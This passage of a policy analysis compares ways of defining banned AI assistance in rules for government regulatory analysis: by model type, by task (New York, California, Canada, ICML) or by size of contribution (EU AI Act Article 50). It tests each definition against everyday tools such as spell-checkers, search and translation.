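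On 22 December the board apologised, saying that its approach and wording had been wrong and had "actually made things worse", and asked people to describe how LLMs were showing up in their work (SFWA). According to one of the survey's answers, LLMs sometimes appear in spell-checkers, grammar checkers and translation software that writers normally use. By 9 February 2026 the survey had 1,930 responses. The president acknowledged in SFWA's *Updates from the Board on AI* (2026) that many members had also asked for help applying the rule to their nominations.

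The association then published guidance in SFWA's *Advocacy Corner* (2026). An author may not use generative AI to create any draft language, change the tone or style of a passage, or summarise and rewrite it. Pasting AI text into a draft is also disqualifying. Authors may generally use spellcheck, rules-based editing tools, standard rule-based software and database searches. They may also use accessibility tools that don't do anything the guidance forbids.

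The guidance is much easier to follow than the rule, but the two aren't fully consistent. The rule still disqualifies a work if the author used an LLM at any point. If the spell-checker in an author's word processor runs on an LLM, using it breaks the rule, even though the guidance accepts spellcheck. A neural grammar checker is a harder case. It isn't rules-based, because it learned from examples, and one could call its corrections an automated transformation of language, even if it only fixed a verb.

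To apply the term "rules-based", authors need to know what kind of model their software uses, but they can't easily find out because software companies often don't tell them. SFWA's technology committee plans a library that explains how much LLM technology common tools contain, from spell-checkers to search engines, and how to turn it off.

The writer Erin Underwood objected to the whole approach in an open letter. Friedman (2025), who reports on the publishing industry, quotes her criticism of "rigid, binary rules that treat all AI involvement as equivalent". Underwood wanted the association to decide which uses should matter. *My Open Letter to That Open Letter About AI in Writing* (2025), a post on the blog Terribleminds, replied that reasonable questions about such tools are usually a "Trojan horse" for many other exceptions. That suspicion makes more sense when an exception covers a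 whole product than when it covers a narrow task, such as correcting spelling.

### Exempting familiar products

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading AI research conference, had to deal with the same embedded features in peer review. For 2026 it offered a strict Policy A and a more permissive Policy B. Policy A prohibits LLMs at every stage of reviewing, except for "inadvertent use in tools that are not traditionally LLM-based", such as web search and spelling and grammar checkers.

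"Traditionally" makes the exemption depend on the product's history. Suppose two grammar checkers send a reviewer's text to the same LLM and return the same corrections. One has been on sale since 2009 and used hand-written rules until last year. The other is new and has always used an LLM. The reviewer may use the first, at least inadvertently, but not the second.

The exemption still applies when a product changes. A search engine that used to list pages and now writes an essay about them is still a web search engine. A machine translator might also be exempt, since translation software is older than LLMs and ICML's list contains only examples. If an agency copied this wording, its analysts could rely on tools that the rule would have prohibited had they been released more recently.

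The word "inadvertent" sets some limit, since a reviewer who clicks a button labelled "rewrite with AI" can't say that she used the LLM by accident. But whether her use is inadvertent depends on what she knows. If she doesn't know that her grammar checker contains an LLM, her use is inadvertent. Once a colleague tells her, she may have to stop, although neither the software nor her review has changed. A careful reviewer who reads the product's documentation therefore ends up with fewer permitted tools than one who doesn't.

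ICML had sensible reasons for an exemption. It surveyed researchers before writing the policy, and one of its aims was to "meet reviewers where they are". Few conferences would want to punish a reviewer because an AI answer appeared above her search results. Reviewers must also read the whole body of the paper themselves, so a search engine has limited influence on what they assess. In regulatory analysis, though, search often determines what evidence the analyst has, so exempting it exposes much more of the work to AI.

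US purchasing rules exempt familiar products more directly. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) excludes any "common commercial product" with embedded AI from its definition of an AI system, and gives word processors and map navigation as examples. A bill in Congress (Lieu 2026) repeats the exemption. This is reasonable for purchasing, because few agencies want a special procedure each time they buy an office software licence. In a rule that keeps AI out of regulatory analysis, the same wording could let an analyst draft the whole preamble with an LLM embedded in her word processor.

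The federal government treats these features as AI for some purposes. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lists AI-assisted tools in word processors among everyday uses of AI, along with writing first drafts and summarising long reports. A drafter who borrows a federal definition should therefore check the purpose it was written for.

### The six tools under each definition

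The results below, several of which are judgement calls, use the EU definition for "any AI system" and the ordinary meaning of the other two terms. They leave out the exemptions that courts and conferences have added.

| Tool | Ban on any AI system | Ban on generative AI | Ban on LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | Probably permits a fixed word list; probably bars a model that learned from people's errors | Permits one that only offers listed words | Bars it only if an LLM makes the corrections |
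| Autocomplete | Bars a neural model; unclear for simple word counts | Bars phrase prediction; unclear for finishing a word | Bars it only if an LLM makes the suggestions |
| Search ranking | Probably permits a keyword formula; bars a ranking model that learned from clicks | Permits a ranked list; bars a written answer | Usually permits a ranked list; bars an LLM's written answer |
| Machine translation | Bars current neural translators | Bars them | Bars an LLM; probably permits a specialised translation model |
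| Transcription | Bars current speech recognition | Unclear, since the software writes text but is supposed to copy speech | Usually permits it, unless the product contains an LLM |
| Summarisation | Probably permits copying sentences by a fixed formula; bars a trained model | Permits copied sentences; bars newly written ones | Bars it if an LLM writes the summary |

Each tool's row contains at least one multiple or uncertain answer because the tool's name covers several technologies. The analyst often can't tell from her screen which one she is using. For example, a translation box looks the same whether a specialised model or an LLM produces the translation.

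The most serious loophole is for a classifier that picks out important comments, which isn't in the table. It writes no prose, like the topic model that groups comments by subject, so a ban on LLMs or generative AI permits it. Suppose staff label 1,000 of the comments on the incident-reporting rule as important or unimportant, the classifier learns to label the rest, and the analyst reads only those it marks as important. A ban on any AI system would probably cover the classifier, because it learned from labelled examples, as a spam filter does.

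A contractor could also have an LLM, rather than staff, label the 1,000 comments and then train the classifier on those labels. The classifier would learn to imitate the LLM's labels for which comments are important. No LLM would be running when the analyst used the classifier, so a rule against "using an LLM in the analysis" might not apply. If the rule's purpose is independence from AI companies, this is close to the influence that the drafters wanted to prevent.

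Wording that describes how an LLM works can also become outdated. A definition might refer to models that predict the next word, but some newer text generators start with a scrambled passage and refine all of it at once. According to Cavello and colleagues' history of legal definitions, after ChatGPT appeared, drafters revised definitions that were based on what AI systems can do to make sure they covered generative models. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed US law that covers automated decision systems whatever their technology, needed no such update.

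A broad ban avoids most of these loopholes but bars a great deal of harmless software. The analyst would break it by looking up a law she can already name with an ordinary search engine, if the engine learned its ranking from data. Her email program probably uses AI too, because it filters spam. Staff who can't avoid breaking the rule every day will probably stop taking it seriously, even for the uses that matter.

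Even the spam filter can do harm if the public can send comments by email, because the filter on that inbox might throw some of them away before anyone reads them. The same model is trivial in the analyst's personal inbox, so the two uses can't be distinguished by describing the model.

### Checking what a product contains

One advantage of a model-type definition is that someone can check whether it applies without watching the analyst work. People may argue for a long time about whether a paragraph contains her own reasoning, but whether her software contains an LLM is a matter of fact, which one person can look up for the whole agency if the maker publishes it.

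Many AI developers publish model cards, documents that describe a model's training, intended uses and limits. Lawfare reports that OMB's December 2025 memo tells agencies to request model or system cards, along with the seller's acceptable use policy, when they buy LLMs. The memo is about political neutrality, but an agency could use the same documents to apply an exclusion rule. The agency wouldn't need the model's weights, the internal numbers that companies guard most closely and that OMB says agencies shouldn't demand. Similarly, the New South Wales court requires an expert who wants permission to use generative AI to name the program and its version, which the court can then look up.

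The documents are harder to get when the seller didn't build the model. OMB warns that the available information then depends on whether the developer will cooperate through the reseller (Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025)). Documents for embedded features may be even harder to get, because a company selling a word processor may not publish a separate card for the model behind one feature.

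Broad definitions are easier to check than narrow ones. For example, Google's statement that Smart Compose uses machine learning is enough to establish that a ban on all AI systems covers it, but not that a ban on LLMs does. A drafter who bars only LLMs must therefore also decide whether staff may use a product whose maker won't say what type of model it uses.

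## Defining AI assistance by what the tool does

Under a function-based definition, only a tool's task determines whether using it counts as AI assistance, so nobody has to find out what the product contains. A translation box is classified the same way whether it runs on an LLM or a specialised model, and its classification doesn't change when the software company replaces one model with another.

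Drafters who define AI assistance by what the tool does have to decide which tasks count and how much of a task the software must take over. Laws usually settle the second point with a verb, such as "support", "facilitate", "assist" or "replace". The best examples come from rules on decisions about individuals, such as hiring, rather than regulatory analysis. They are still useful because officials in New York and California changed the verbs during drafting, and the changes show how much each verb covers.

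### New York removes "support"

New York's LOADinG Act, signed in late 2024, dealt with automated decisions by state agencies. The New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)* (2023) covered software that uses algorithms, computational models or AI techniques "to automate, support, or replace human decision-making". Nearly all software uses algorithms, so the definition's scope depended on the three verbs, and "support" is broad enough to describe even a pocket calculator used in deciding a benefit claim.

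The act then narrowed its scope by requiring "meaningful human review" only when agencies used a system to deliver public assistance, or when the system would materially affect people's rights, safety or welfare. Agencies also had to assess such systems at least every two years.

Legislators rewrote the act before these duties began. The amending bill, from the New York State Senate (2025), strikes out "support", adds "materially" and limits the definition to employment decisions. It also removes the human review and the assessments, and repeals the act's short title, "LOADinG Act". The governor signed the changes on 14 February 2025, according to the newsletter Byte Back. Agencies must now publish a yearly list of the tools that meet the definition, with a description, a starting date and a summary of purpose for each.

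The current definition, in Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 401* (2025), covers software that agencies use "to materially automate or replace human decision-making regarding employment", including pay, hiring, discipline, promotion and dismissal. It probably doesn't cover software that only gives a manager information to consider.

In December 2025 the governor signed another act, which Williams, in *NY Gov. Hochul Signs Bill Requiring Government AI Safeguards*, described as covering bodies from law enforcement to local school districts. Its definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 501 Definitions* (2025), brought back "support" by using the original three verbs, and would have applied from December 2026. A bill from the New York State Senate (2026) then repealed that part of the act, and BillTrack50's *NY S08831* (2026) records that the bill became law on 13 February.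 Two weeks later, the New York State Senate's *Automated Decision-making In Government Agencies* (2026) still listed the repealed article, with a note giving July 2028 as the repeal date, so a drafter looking for a model could easily copy the repealed definition.

New York keeps a wider test for its public inventory of AI systems, which covers those that would "control, have a material impact on, or meaningfully influence" activities affecting the public's safety, welfare or rights. "Meaningfully influence" is close in meaning to "support". Legislators may have been more willing to accept a wide definition because the only consequence was an entry on a list.

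### What the spellcheck exemption covers

All these versions of the decision-making definition share an exemption that seems intended for everyday tools. It covers software "used primarily for basic computerized processes", such as calculators, "spellcheck tools", "autocorrect functions", spreadsheets and electronic communications. It also covers tools used only for internal management, such as ordering office supplies. But exempt software must not "materially affect" anyone's rights, freedoms, benefits, safety or welfare.

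The word "primarily" makes the exemption depend on the software's main use. Suppose the analyst on the incident-reporting rule spends 95% of her time in a word processor typing and correcting text, and once a month clicks a button that has an LLM draft a cost estimate. If "software" means the whole product, she uses it primarily for a basic process. If it means the feature, the button is separate software used mainly for drafting, and the exemption doesn't cover it. The text doesn't specify which meaning applies, or whether the main use is hers, her agency's or that of all the product's customers.

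The condition about material effects keeps the word "primarily" from exempting too much. A manager might use a spreadsheet mostly for budgets, then add a formula that picks which employees to dismiss. The spreadsheet would be exempt under "primarily" alone, but it loses the exemption because the dismissals materially affect the employees. The plural "do not" is a little awkward after "any software" and "any tool", and a lawyer could argue about which items the condition applies to. The sensible reading is that it applies to all of them.

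Software that loses the exemption is an "automated employment decision-making tool" only if it also materially automates or replaces a decision. If the manager only glances at the spreadsheet before making up her own mind, the spreadsheet may be neither exempt nor covered. The exemption mattered more in the 2024 version, because a calculator supports many decisions but replaces few.

The condition would work badly in an exclusion rule for regulatory analysis. The incident-reporting rule is supposed to affect people's safety, so a spreadsheet that helps calculate its costs arguably affects their safety too. The exclusion could then bar the economist from using her spreadsheet and her calculator. Drafters who borrow the New York text should replace effects on the public with effects on the analysis, such as whether the tool could change a finding, an option or a reason.

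### California goes from "facilitate" to "replace"

California's privacy regulator narrowed its definition in much the same way and published its reasons. The California Privacy Protection Agency was writing rules for businesses that use personal information to make important decisions about people, for instance on jobs, loans or housing. The wording went through three main stages:

| Version | What the technology had to do |
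|---|---|
| Draft of late 2023 | Make or execute a decision, or "facilitate human decisionmaking", as all or part of a system |
| Drafts of 2024 | Execute a decision, replace human decision-making, or "substantially facilitate" it |
| Final text of 2025 | Replace human decision-making, or "substantially replace" it |

The first version of California's automated decisionmaking rules, which Inside Privacy's *CPPA Releases Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* describes as broad, would have covered almost any program that a decision-maker consults. Under the March 2024 draft, in AGORA's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024), technology "substantially" facilitates a decision when a person uses its output as "a key factor", such as when a reviewer treats a score as a primary factor in a significant decision about someone. The California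 Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), which began the formal rulemaking process that November, kept the verb "facilitate".

The March draft also exempted a list of tools, including spellchecking, calculators, databases, spreadsheets and spam filters, as long as they didn't do any of the three things in the definition. To prevent abuse, it gave the example of a business that uses spreadsheet formulas to determine which employees to dismiss. That business would be using automated decision-making technology. A later draft had a similar example about promotions, but according to the National Law Review, it is missing from the final text.

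The final rules can still cover a spreadsheet. The agency deleted the examples as unnecessary but kept the condition that the listed tools must "not replace human decisionmaking". That condition is a better model for an exclusion rule than New York's exemption. It has no "primarily", so a product's main use doesn't exempt its other uses, and it depends on what the software did in the decision rather than how much the decision matters to the public.

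Changing the verb exempted far more uses of software than deleting the examples did. Suppose software scores 500 job applicants and a recruiter relies mainly on the scores, but also reads the applications and can overrule the software. Under the 2024 drafts, the business was using automated decision-making technology because the score was a key factor. Under the final text it isn't, because "substantially replace" means using the output to make a decision without human involvement.

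The final rules don't accept just any human involvement. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review the output and other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision

The California Privacy Protection Agency said it narrowed the definition to concentrate on the riskier uses, simplify matters for businesses, and bring the definition closer to those of other jurisdictions, as many comments had recommended. One critic, whose comment the agency published, argued that the draft went beyond the statute because "automated" means working without human control. Governor Gavin Newsom had also urged the agency not to stifle the industry, and Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*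 describes the final rules as reflecting his concerns.

These reasons mostly concern the cost of regulating many businesses. The agency didn't find that software is harmless once a person reviews its output, and it said it might revisit the definition. A government office that applies an exclusion rule to a few dozen analysts can use a broader verb in its definition than California could.

During the same revision, the California Privacy Protection Agency deleted its definition of "artificial intelligence". A commenter worried that companies would then claim their algorithms were AI and therefore exempt. The agency disagreed, because its rules apply to any technology that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making. A definition based on what a tool does can avoid the argument over whether the tool counts as AI, which takes up much of the debate over definitions based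 on model type.

### Which decision the software replaces

Whether a tool supports or replaces a decision depends on how finely the drafters divide the work. Suppose an LLM marks 600 of the 20,000 comments on the incident-reporting rule as significant, and the analyst reads those carefully and writes the agency's response. The LLM has only supported the decision about what the final rule should say, but if the drafters treat choosing which comments to read as a separate decision, the LLM has replaced the analyst in making it for the other 19,400.

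The recruiter's case can change in the same way. If she reads only the 20 highest-scoring applications, a person is involved in hiring one of those 20 applicants, but arguably nobody is involved in rejecting the other 480.

A rule that bars software from "replacing" human judgement needs to list the judgements it covers. These might include which evidence to read, how much weight to give it, which options to consider and which to choose. Without such a list, the rule would allow almost any use of software as long as an official signs the final document.

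Drafters could instead choose a wider verb. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, covers any technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers. It names regression and rules-based systems among the techniques, so a department can't avoid the directive by using simple software. The wording is close to New York's original and also relies on a second step, which in Canada's case limits the directive to administrative decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as a decision on a benefit application.

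An exclusion rule that copied the word "assists" without that second step would bar nearly every tool. The economist's regression assists her judgement about costs, and so does the program that draws her charts. A database that finds a statute by its number assists her too.

Researchers who write systematic reviews use a narrower definition. These reviews collect all the studies on a question, assess their quality and combine the results, which is much closer to regulatory analysis than hiring is. In 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence issued a joint position statement on AI. It holds authors responsible for their reviews, calls for human oversight, and requires them to report any AI or automation that "makes or suggests judgements". These judgements include whether a study is eligible for the review and how likely its results are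 to be biased.

"Suggests" covers the LLM that marks 600 comments, no matter how the drafters divide the work, because marking a comment as significant suggests that it matters more than the rest. "Judgements" excludes a calculator, which assists the economist but does not determine which costs to include. However, the organisations use the phrase to decide what authors must disclose. An author who is unsure whether a tool counts can disclose it, whereas an analyst under an exclusion rule would have to stop using it, so vague wording is a bigger problem for the analyst.

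Applying each verb to the marked comments shows how far apart they are. The table treats the wording as if it covered regulatory analysis:

| Wording | Does it cover the LLM that marks 600 comments? |
|---|---|
| New York, 2024: "automate, support, or replace" | Yes |
| New York, now: "materially automate or replace" | Only if choosing which comments to read counts as a decision |
| California, 2024 drafts: "substantially facilitate" | Yes, if the marks are a key factor |
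| California, final: "replace" or "substantially replace" | Only if choosing which comments to read counts as a decision, and no qualified person reviews the choice |
| Canada: "assists or replaces" | Yes |
| Systematic reviews: "makes or suggests judgements" | Yes |

### Understanding a document and judging it

ICML, the machine learning conference whose strict Policy A exempts traditional tools, based its other policy, Policy B, on tasks. Reviewers under Policy B may use LLMs to understand a paper and related work, and to polish reviews they have written. They may not ask an LLM about the paper's strengths and weaknesses, or have it suggest key points, outline the review or write it. The distinction depends on whether the LLM helps the reviewer read or does the assessment for her, even if the output is equally long in both cases.

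In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain how the organisers chose which tasks to permit. Their priority was to keep reviewers from delegating the evaluation of papers. They were less sure about polishing, so they surveyed past reviewers. About 70% of respondents said they were likely to use LLMs to polish their own text, and about 40% said a ban on writing help would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing. The organisers allowed polishing, although this meant giving up some software for detecting LLM text.

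Only about one in seven of the people contacted replied, 150 to the first survey and 74 to the second. The survey results are a rough guide to what volunteers would tolerate and don't show that polishing is safe. Unlike a project run by volunteers, an agency pays its analysts and can tell them how to work.

Summarising was the next most common use after polishing, explaining background and searching for related work. The organisers barred it because they wanted to keep human assessment at the centre of reviewing. This seems right, since summarising a paper means deciding what in it is worth mentioning. But the policy's short list of prohibited uses doesn't include summarising, and a reviewer who read only the list might well think a summary counts as help in understanding the paper.

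In practice, the two can be nearly the same request. If she asks the LLM to "explain section 3", she may get a shorter version of section 3, but she may also get a remark that the proof relies on an unusual assumption, which is the start of a criticism. Agarwal and colleagues expected the main difficulty with Policy B to be making clear which uses it allows.

The distinction is even harder to draw in regulatory analysis. When a reviewer misunderstands a paper, its authors can usually reply. When the analyst asks an LLM what "serious incident" means in another country's law, the answer is a legal interpretation, and her choice between a three-day and a thirty-day deadline may depend on it. Help in understanding a source is safest when it concerns general background, such as what a confidence interval is, and riskiest when the agency has to decide what the source means.

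Policy B also lets reviewers search for related work with an LLM. This is a small concession in peer review because the paper being reviewed is fixed, but the same search in regulatory analysis would determine much of the analyst's evidence.

### The six tools and the judgement test

To apply "makes or suggests a judgement" to the everyday tools, a drafter first needs a working meaning for "judgement". A reasonable one is a choice on which informed people could disagree and which could change a finding, an option or a reason in the analysis. For the incident-reporting rule, the results might be:

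| Tool | Does it make or suggest a judgement? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | No | It offers "developer" for "developr" |
| Autocomplete | No when it finishes a word; yes when it offers a claim | It offers "minimal" after "the cost would be" |
| Search ranking | Yes, unless she is looking for a document she can name | It puts a company's white paper above an independent study |
| Machine translation | Usually not, but yes where the original is ambiguous | It decides who must report when a Korean sentence has no subject |
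| Transcription | Usually not, but it may have to choose between unclear words | It writes "can" where the witness may have said "can't" |
| Summarisation | Yes | It leaves out that a study covered only four companies |

For several tools not in the table, the test gives clearer answers than a ban based on model type. It covers the classifier that picks out important comments, even though that tool writes no prose and contains no LLM. It permits an ordinary regression, because the economist chose the variables and the formula and the software only did the arithmetic. If a program tried hundreds of variables and recommended the best ten, it would be suggesting a judgement, so the test would cover it.

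A test based on what the tool does could also cover software without any AI, such as Justin Fox's keyword search in the NEH case, if the agency treated a match as a reason to cancel a grant. That is an advantage if the rule's purpose is accountable reasoning. If the purpose is independence from AI companies, barring a word search makes no sense, and the drafters should limit the test to tools that contain an AI model.

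The judgement test also misses some errors that matter for independence. A translation model that turns "must" into "should" hasn't made a judgement in the sense above, because the sentence has only one correct reading. But the error still changes the analysis, as does a sentence invented by transcription software. The test therefore suits the goal of accountable reasoning best, and a rule meant to protect independence needs a separate provision for translation and transcription.

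### Products with many uses

The same word processor can correct a comma, translate a paragraph and draft an argument for a thirty-day deadline. A function-based rule works well here only if it applies to each use rather than to the product. New York's exemption shows how drafters can adopt product-based wording by accident. They began with tasks, "basic computerized processes", but by adding the word "primarily" they exempted the software that people mostly use for those tasks.

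An agency could make the same mistake when it approves software. Suppose it approves a program as a "grammar tool" because analysts use it for grammar. A year later, the company adds a button that suggests counterarguments. Because the agency approved the product by name, the approval also covers the new button, even though nobody at the agency decided to permit that task.

Even when the rule names tasks, an analyst can describe one task as another. She might ask a chatbot to "polish" three rough notes into two pages, which would require the model to supply the reasons connecting them. She might also ask it to list considerations for and against a three-day deadline without asking which side is stronger. The model would still be choosing which considerations to include, even though it recommended neither side. A definition that uses the word "suggests" probably covers both requests, while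 one that uses "replaces" probably covers neither.

### Human review in name only

Any definition based on "replace" gives agencies an easy way out, which is to put a person at the end of the process. Suppose software recommends a response to each of the 20,000 comments and an official approves them all in a four-hour afternoon. She has spent 0.72 seconds on each one:

4 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 20,000 = 0.72 seconds

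She probably wouldn't meet California's three conditions for human involvement, because she can't have reviewed the output and other relevant information in that time. Fox might not have met them either, since he never read the grant applications. But the review condition is much harder to satisfy on paper than the other two. A training certificate can show that she understands the output, and a job description can show that she has authority.

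Formal authority to overrule software can also have little effect in practice. At HUD, staff who disagreed with SweetREX had to explain why in writing, while agreeing took no effort. An agency could meet all three of California's conditions and still arrange the work so that people rarely overrule the software.

The rate of disagreement alone cannot show whether a review is real. Fox's apparent failure to overrule ChatGPT even once was damning, but a careful reviewer of a very accurate tool would also rarely disagree. To distinguish careful review from automatic approval, the agency would need to include some recommendations it knows to be wrong among those she reviews and see whether she catches them.

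A rule against software that suggests judgements doesn't need any of this, because later human review can't make a barred use acceptable. This is the main argument for the wider verb, "suggests". But the agency also gives up suggestions that a conscientious official would have checked properly, including an LLM's list of possible weaknesses in a finished draft.

### Search ranking

The judgement test is hardest to apply to search, because a ranked list always implies which documents matter, whether a keyword formula or a trained model produced it. Taken literally, the rule would bar both kinds of search. The analyst could look up documents she already knew about but would have no practical way to find others among 100,000.

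She can't solve this by refusing to rank the results, because they have to appear in some order and she will probably read the first ones more carefully. If they are sorted by date, she at least knows what the order means, and it doesn't depend on a judgment about which study is better. But if she stops after 60 studies, the evidence she has read will depend on when each study was published.

Exempting all search would be simple, but search is one of the tools with the most influence over what an analyst reads, and the exemption would include engines that put a written answer above the results. A narrower exemption could cover looking up a named document, sorting by a property the analyst chooses, such as date or author, and running a ranked search if she also uses a second method to look for what it missed. Ranked search would still fail the test because the software suggests what to read,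 so a drafter who wants to permit it should name it in the rule as an exception.

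## Defining AI assistance by how much the tool contributes

A grammar checker that fixes one verb and an LLM that rewrites a whole page are both editing, so a rule that lists permitted tasks may treat them alike. A contribution-based definition separates them by how much of the text they change. The US Copyright Office, an authors' association and a scientific society use versions of this approach, and the European Union uses one to decide which AI output needs a machine-readable mark.

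The approach matches how most people think about spell-checkers, which contribute so little that using one hardly seems to count as assistance. But the drafter has to decide what to measure, and the amount of text a tool produces is often a poor guide to how much it changed the analysis.

### Three ways to measure a contribution

The simplest measure is the software's share of the final text:

machine share = words the software produced ÷ all words in the final text

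If an LLM writes 600 words of a 6,000-word preamble, its share is 10%.

Another measure compares the text before and after the software changed it. Edit distance, which spell-checkers calculate in letters, can also count whole words added, removed or replaced. Dividing by the length makes long and short texts comparable:

relative change = word edits ÷ words in the original

A drafter can also compare the length of what went in with the length of what came out:

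length ratio = words in the output ÷ words in the input

When a model corrects a page, the ratio of words it returns to words it was given is about 1. If an analyst types 40 words of notes and gets 600 back, the ratio is 15, and the model has probably supplied most of the content. A summary that shortens a 20,000-word study to 400 words has a ratio of only 0.02, even though the model chose what to leave out. A rule based on this measure would have to bar very low ratios as well as high ones, and it would still miss a complete rewrite of the same length as the original.

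Some organisations do use percentages. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes a planned certificate for books, Authortegrity, that defined "human-authored" as at least 50% human-created content. By that definition, the analysis for the incident-reporting rule could count as human-authored even if an LLM wrote the whole cost estimate and the comparison of deadlines, as long as staff wrote an equally long account of the legal background.

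The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a society for researchers who work on human language with computers, has a stricter limit, though it applies to text reuse rather than AI assistance. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) allows no more than a 10% overlap between the text a paper presents as original and other published or submitted work. This limit is workable because an editor can compare the two texts. An agency often couldn't make that comparison for AI assistance, because the AI's version is lost when an analyst edits it without saving a copy.

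### One word in twelve

Suppose a draft contains the sentence "The agency may require developers to report serious incidents within fifteen days", and a grammar tool changes "may" to "must". Before the change, the agency could decide whether to demand reports. Afterwards it has no choice. The tool has changed the whole legal effect of the sentence, but the measures barely register it:

machine share = 1 ÷ 12 = 8.3%

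relative change = 1 ÷ 12 = 8.3%

length ratio = 12 ÷ 12 = 1

The change looks even smaller when measured in characters. Turning "may" into "must" takes three character edits, equal to 3.7% of the sentence's 81 characters, including spaces. One word is about 0.003% of a 30,000-word document.

A harmless change can score higher. If the tool writes "The agency may require that developers report serious incidents within 15 days", the meaning is the same, but the tool has added "that", removed "to" and replaced "fifteen" with "15". The relative change is 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. A rule that allowed changes of up to 10% would therefore bar this rewording but permit the edit that creates a new legal duty.

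A drafter might try to repair the measure by giving important words more weight:

weighted change = total weight of the changed words ÷ total weight of all the words

If "may" has a weight of 50 and the other eleven words have a weight of 1 each, changing "may" scores 50 ÷ 61, or 82%. But the tool would also change the law if it changed "fifteen" to "fifty", "days" to "weeks" or "developers" to "deployers", or dropped "serious", so those words need a high weight too. If the drafter gives all twelve words a weight of 50, changing "may" scores 50 ÷ 600, which is 8.3% again.

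### Translation, dictation and outlines

Every word of a machine translation comes from the software, so its machine share is 100%, even though a translation isn't supposed to add ideas. The length ratio doesn't help much either. Korean attaches to its nouns many grammatical markers that English writes as separate words, so a faithful English translation may have many more words than the original.

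The machine share also depends on what the analyst does with the translation. Two translated pages of the Korean regulator's report count in full if she pastes them into an appendix, but not at all if she reads them and describes them in her own words. Either way, she relies on the software equally, and a mistranslated duty would mislead her. Search results and summaries that she only reads also add nothing to the share.

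Dictation is a clearer case of overreach. If the analyst injures her wrist and dictates the whole preamble, the software types every word, so a literal reading of the machine share gives 100%, although she chose all the words herself. The drafter can avoid this by counting only words that the software chose. This change would allow dictation, though speech recognition makes some choices when a word is unclear. It would still bar machine translation, which chooses every word.

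An outline can greatly influence an analysis even if none of its wording appears in the final text. Suppose the analyst asks an LLM how to organise the case for the incident-reporting rule, and it suggests five headings: the danger, the failure of voluntary reporting, the three-day deadline, the costs, and the conclusion. She rewords the headings and writes all 6,000 words herself. The machine share is zero, and there is no earlier draft to compare with the final one. But the outline had no section for a thirty-day deadline, so the analysis may never seriously consider one.

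### The EU's test of standard editing

Some rules depend on how much the software changed the meaning rather than on a percentage. The most detailed example, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, requires companies that provide generative AI to mark the output so that software can detect its origin. It exempts AI that performs "an assistive function for standard editing" and AI that doesn't "substantially alter" the user's input or its meaning. It also exempts certain police work.

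The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply these exceptions. The Commission published them on 20 July 2026, and the duties took effect on 2 August. Like its earlier guidelines on what counts as AI, they aren't binding. Generative systems that were already on the market have until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

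The Commission interprets standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without creating new content, for instance through "small edits to improve readability and grammar". An edit goes beyond standard editing if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The exception for minor alterations depends on similar factors, and the Commission expects each case to be assessed separately.

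The Commission sorts the common uses of text software like this:

- Spelling and grammar correction need no mark, and neither does minor polishing that leaves the substance, meaning and style alone.
- Translations and transcriptions of conversations need no mark.
- Summaries need one, and so does rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning beyond minor correction.

Changing "may" to "must" alters only a few letters, but it isn't standard editing because it affects the meaning. Testing for a change in meaning is clearly better than counting words. The Commission also applies the exceptions to each use of a system, so if the same program corrects commas and writes summaries, only the summaries need marks. New York's exemption for software "used primarily" for basic processes might not make that distinction.

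To apply this test, somebody has to notice that the meaning has changed. A company can decide in advance to mark everything its "summarise" button produces, but it can't easily predict which of its grammar corrections will turn a power into a duty. An agency that used the same test in an exclusion rule would have to rely on the analyst to compare the two versions, and she might discover only afterwards that she had used barred assistance.

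It is also unclear whether a change of style alone goes beyond standard editing. Suppose an LLM turns the analyst's stiff legal paragraph into plain English without changing what it means. Under the general test, a material change of style is enough. But the Commission's example of rewriting that needs a mark changes "style, structure and meaning", which suggests that all three have to change. A drafter who cares only about the analysis could leave style out of the test, provided that words such as "perhaps" and "might" count as meaning.

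The draft of 8 May listed AI translations among the substantive changes that would require marking (Covington, 2026). Ten weeks later, the European Commission's final text exempted them. An exclusion rule that borrowed the May wording would therefore bar AI translation, while the final wording would allow it.

Even the final text treats translation in two ways. Article 50(4) separately requires organisations to tell readers when they use AI to write or alter text informing the public on matters of public interest, which include public administration. This duty doesn't apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. One of the Commission's examples of exempt text is a translation that has "undergone human review", which implies that an unreviewed one wouldn't be exempt. Both treatments can be right in law, because Article 50(4) has no exception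 for standard editing. But they show that even the officials who exempted translations from marking didn't assume that readers could always trust the translations.

The review must address the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spell-check or a quick approval doesn't count. The exception no longer applies if someone uses AI to make a substantive change after the editor has approved the text. An agency could usefully copy this last rule, because an official's approval means little if an LLM can rewrite the analysis afterwards.

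All of this concerns labelling, not exclusion. The Commission gives the purpose of the marks as helping people distinguish AI content from other content, to protect them from deception and manipulation. That purpose explains several exemptions that would be loopholes in a rule on regulatory analysis:

- Systems that only select or rank existing content are outside Article 50(2), which would include an LLM that picks 600 comments out of 20,000.
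- Very short outputs, such as single words, are outside it too. That would cover autocomplete offering "minimal" after "the cost would be".
- AI that extracts and organises data for internal analysis needs no mark, as long as it doesn't summarise the data.

When software ranks the evidence behind a preamble, readers aren't deceived about who wrote it, but the analysis may still depend heavily on the ranking.

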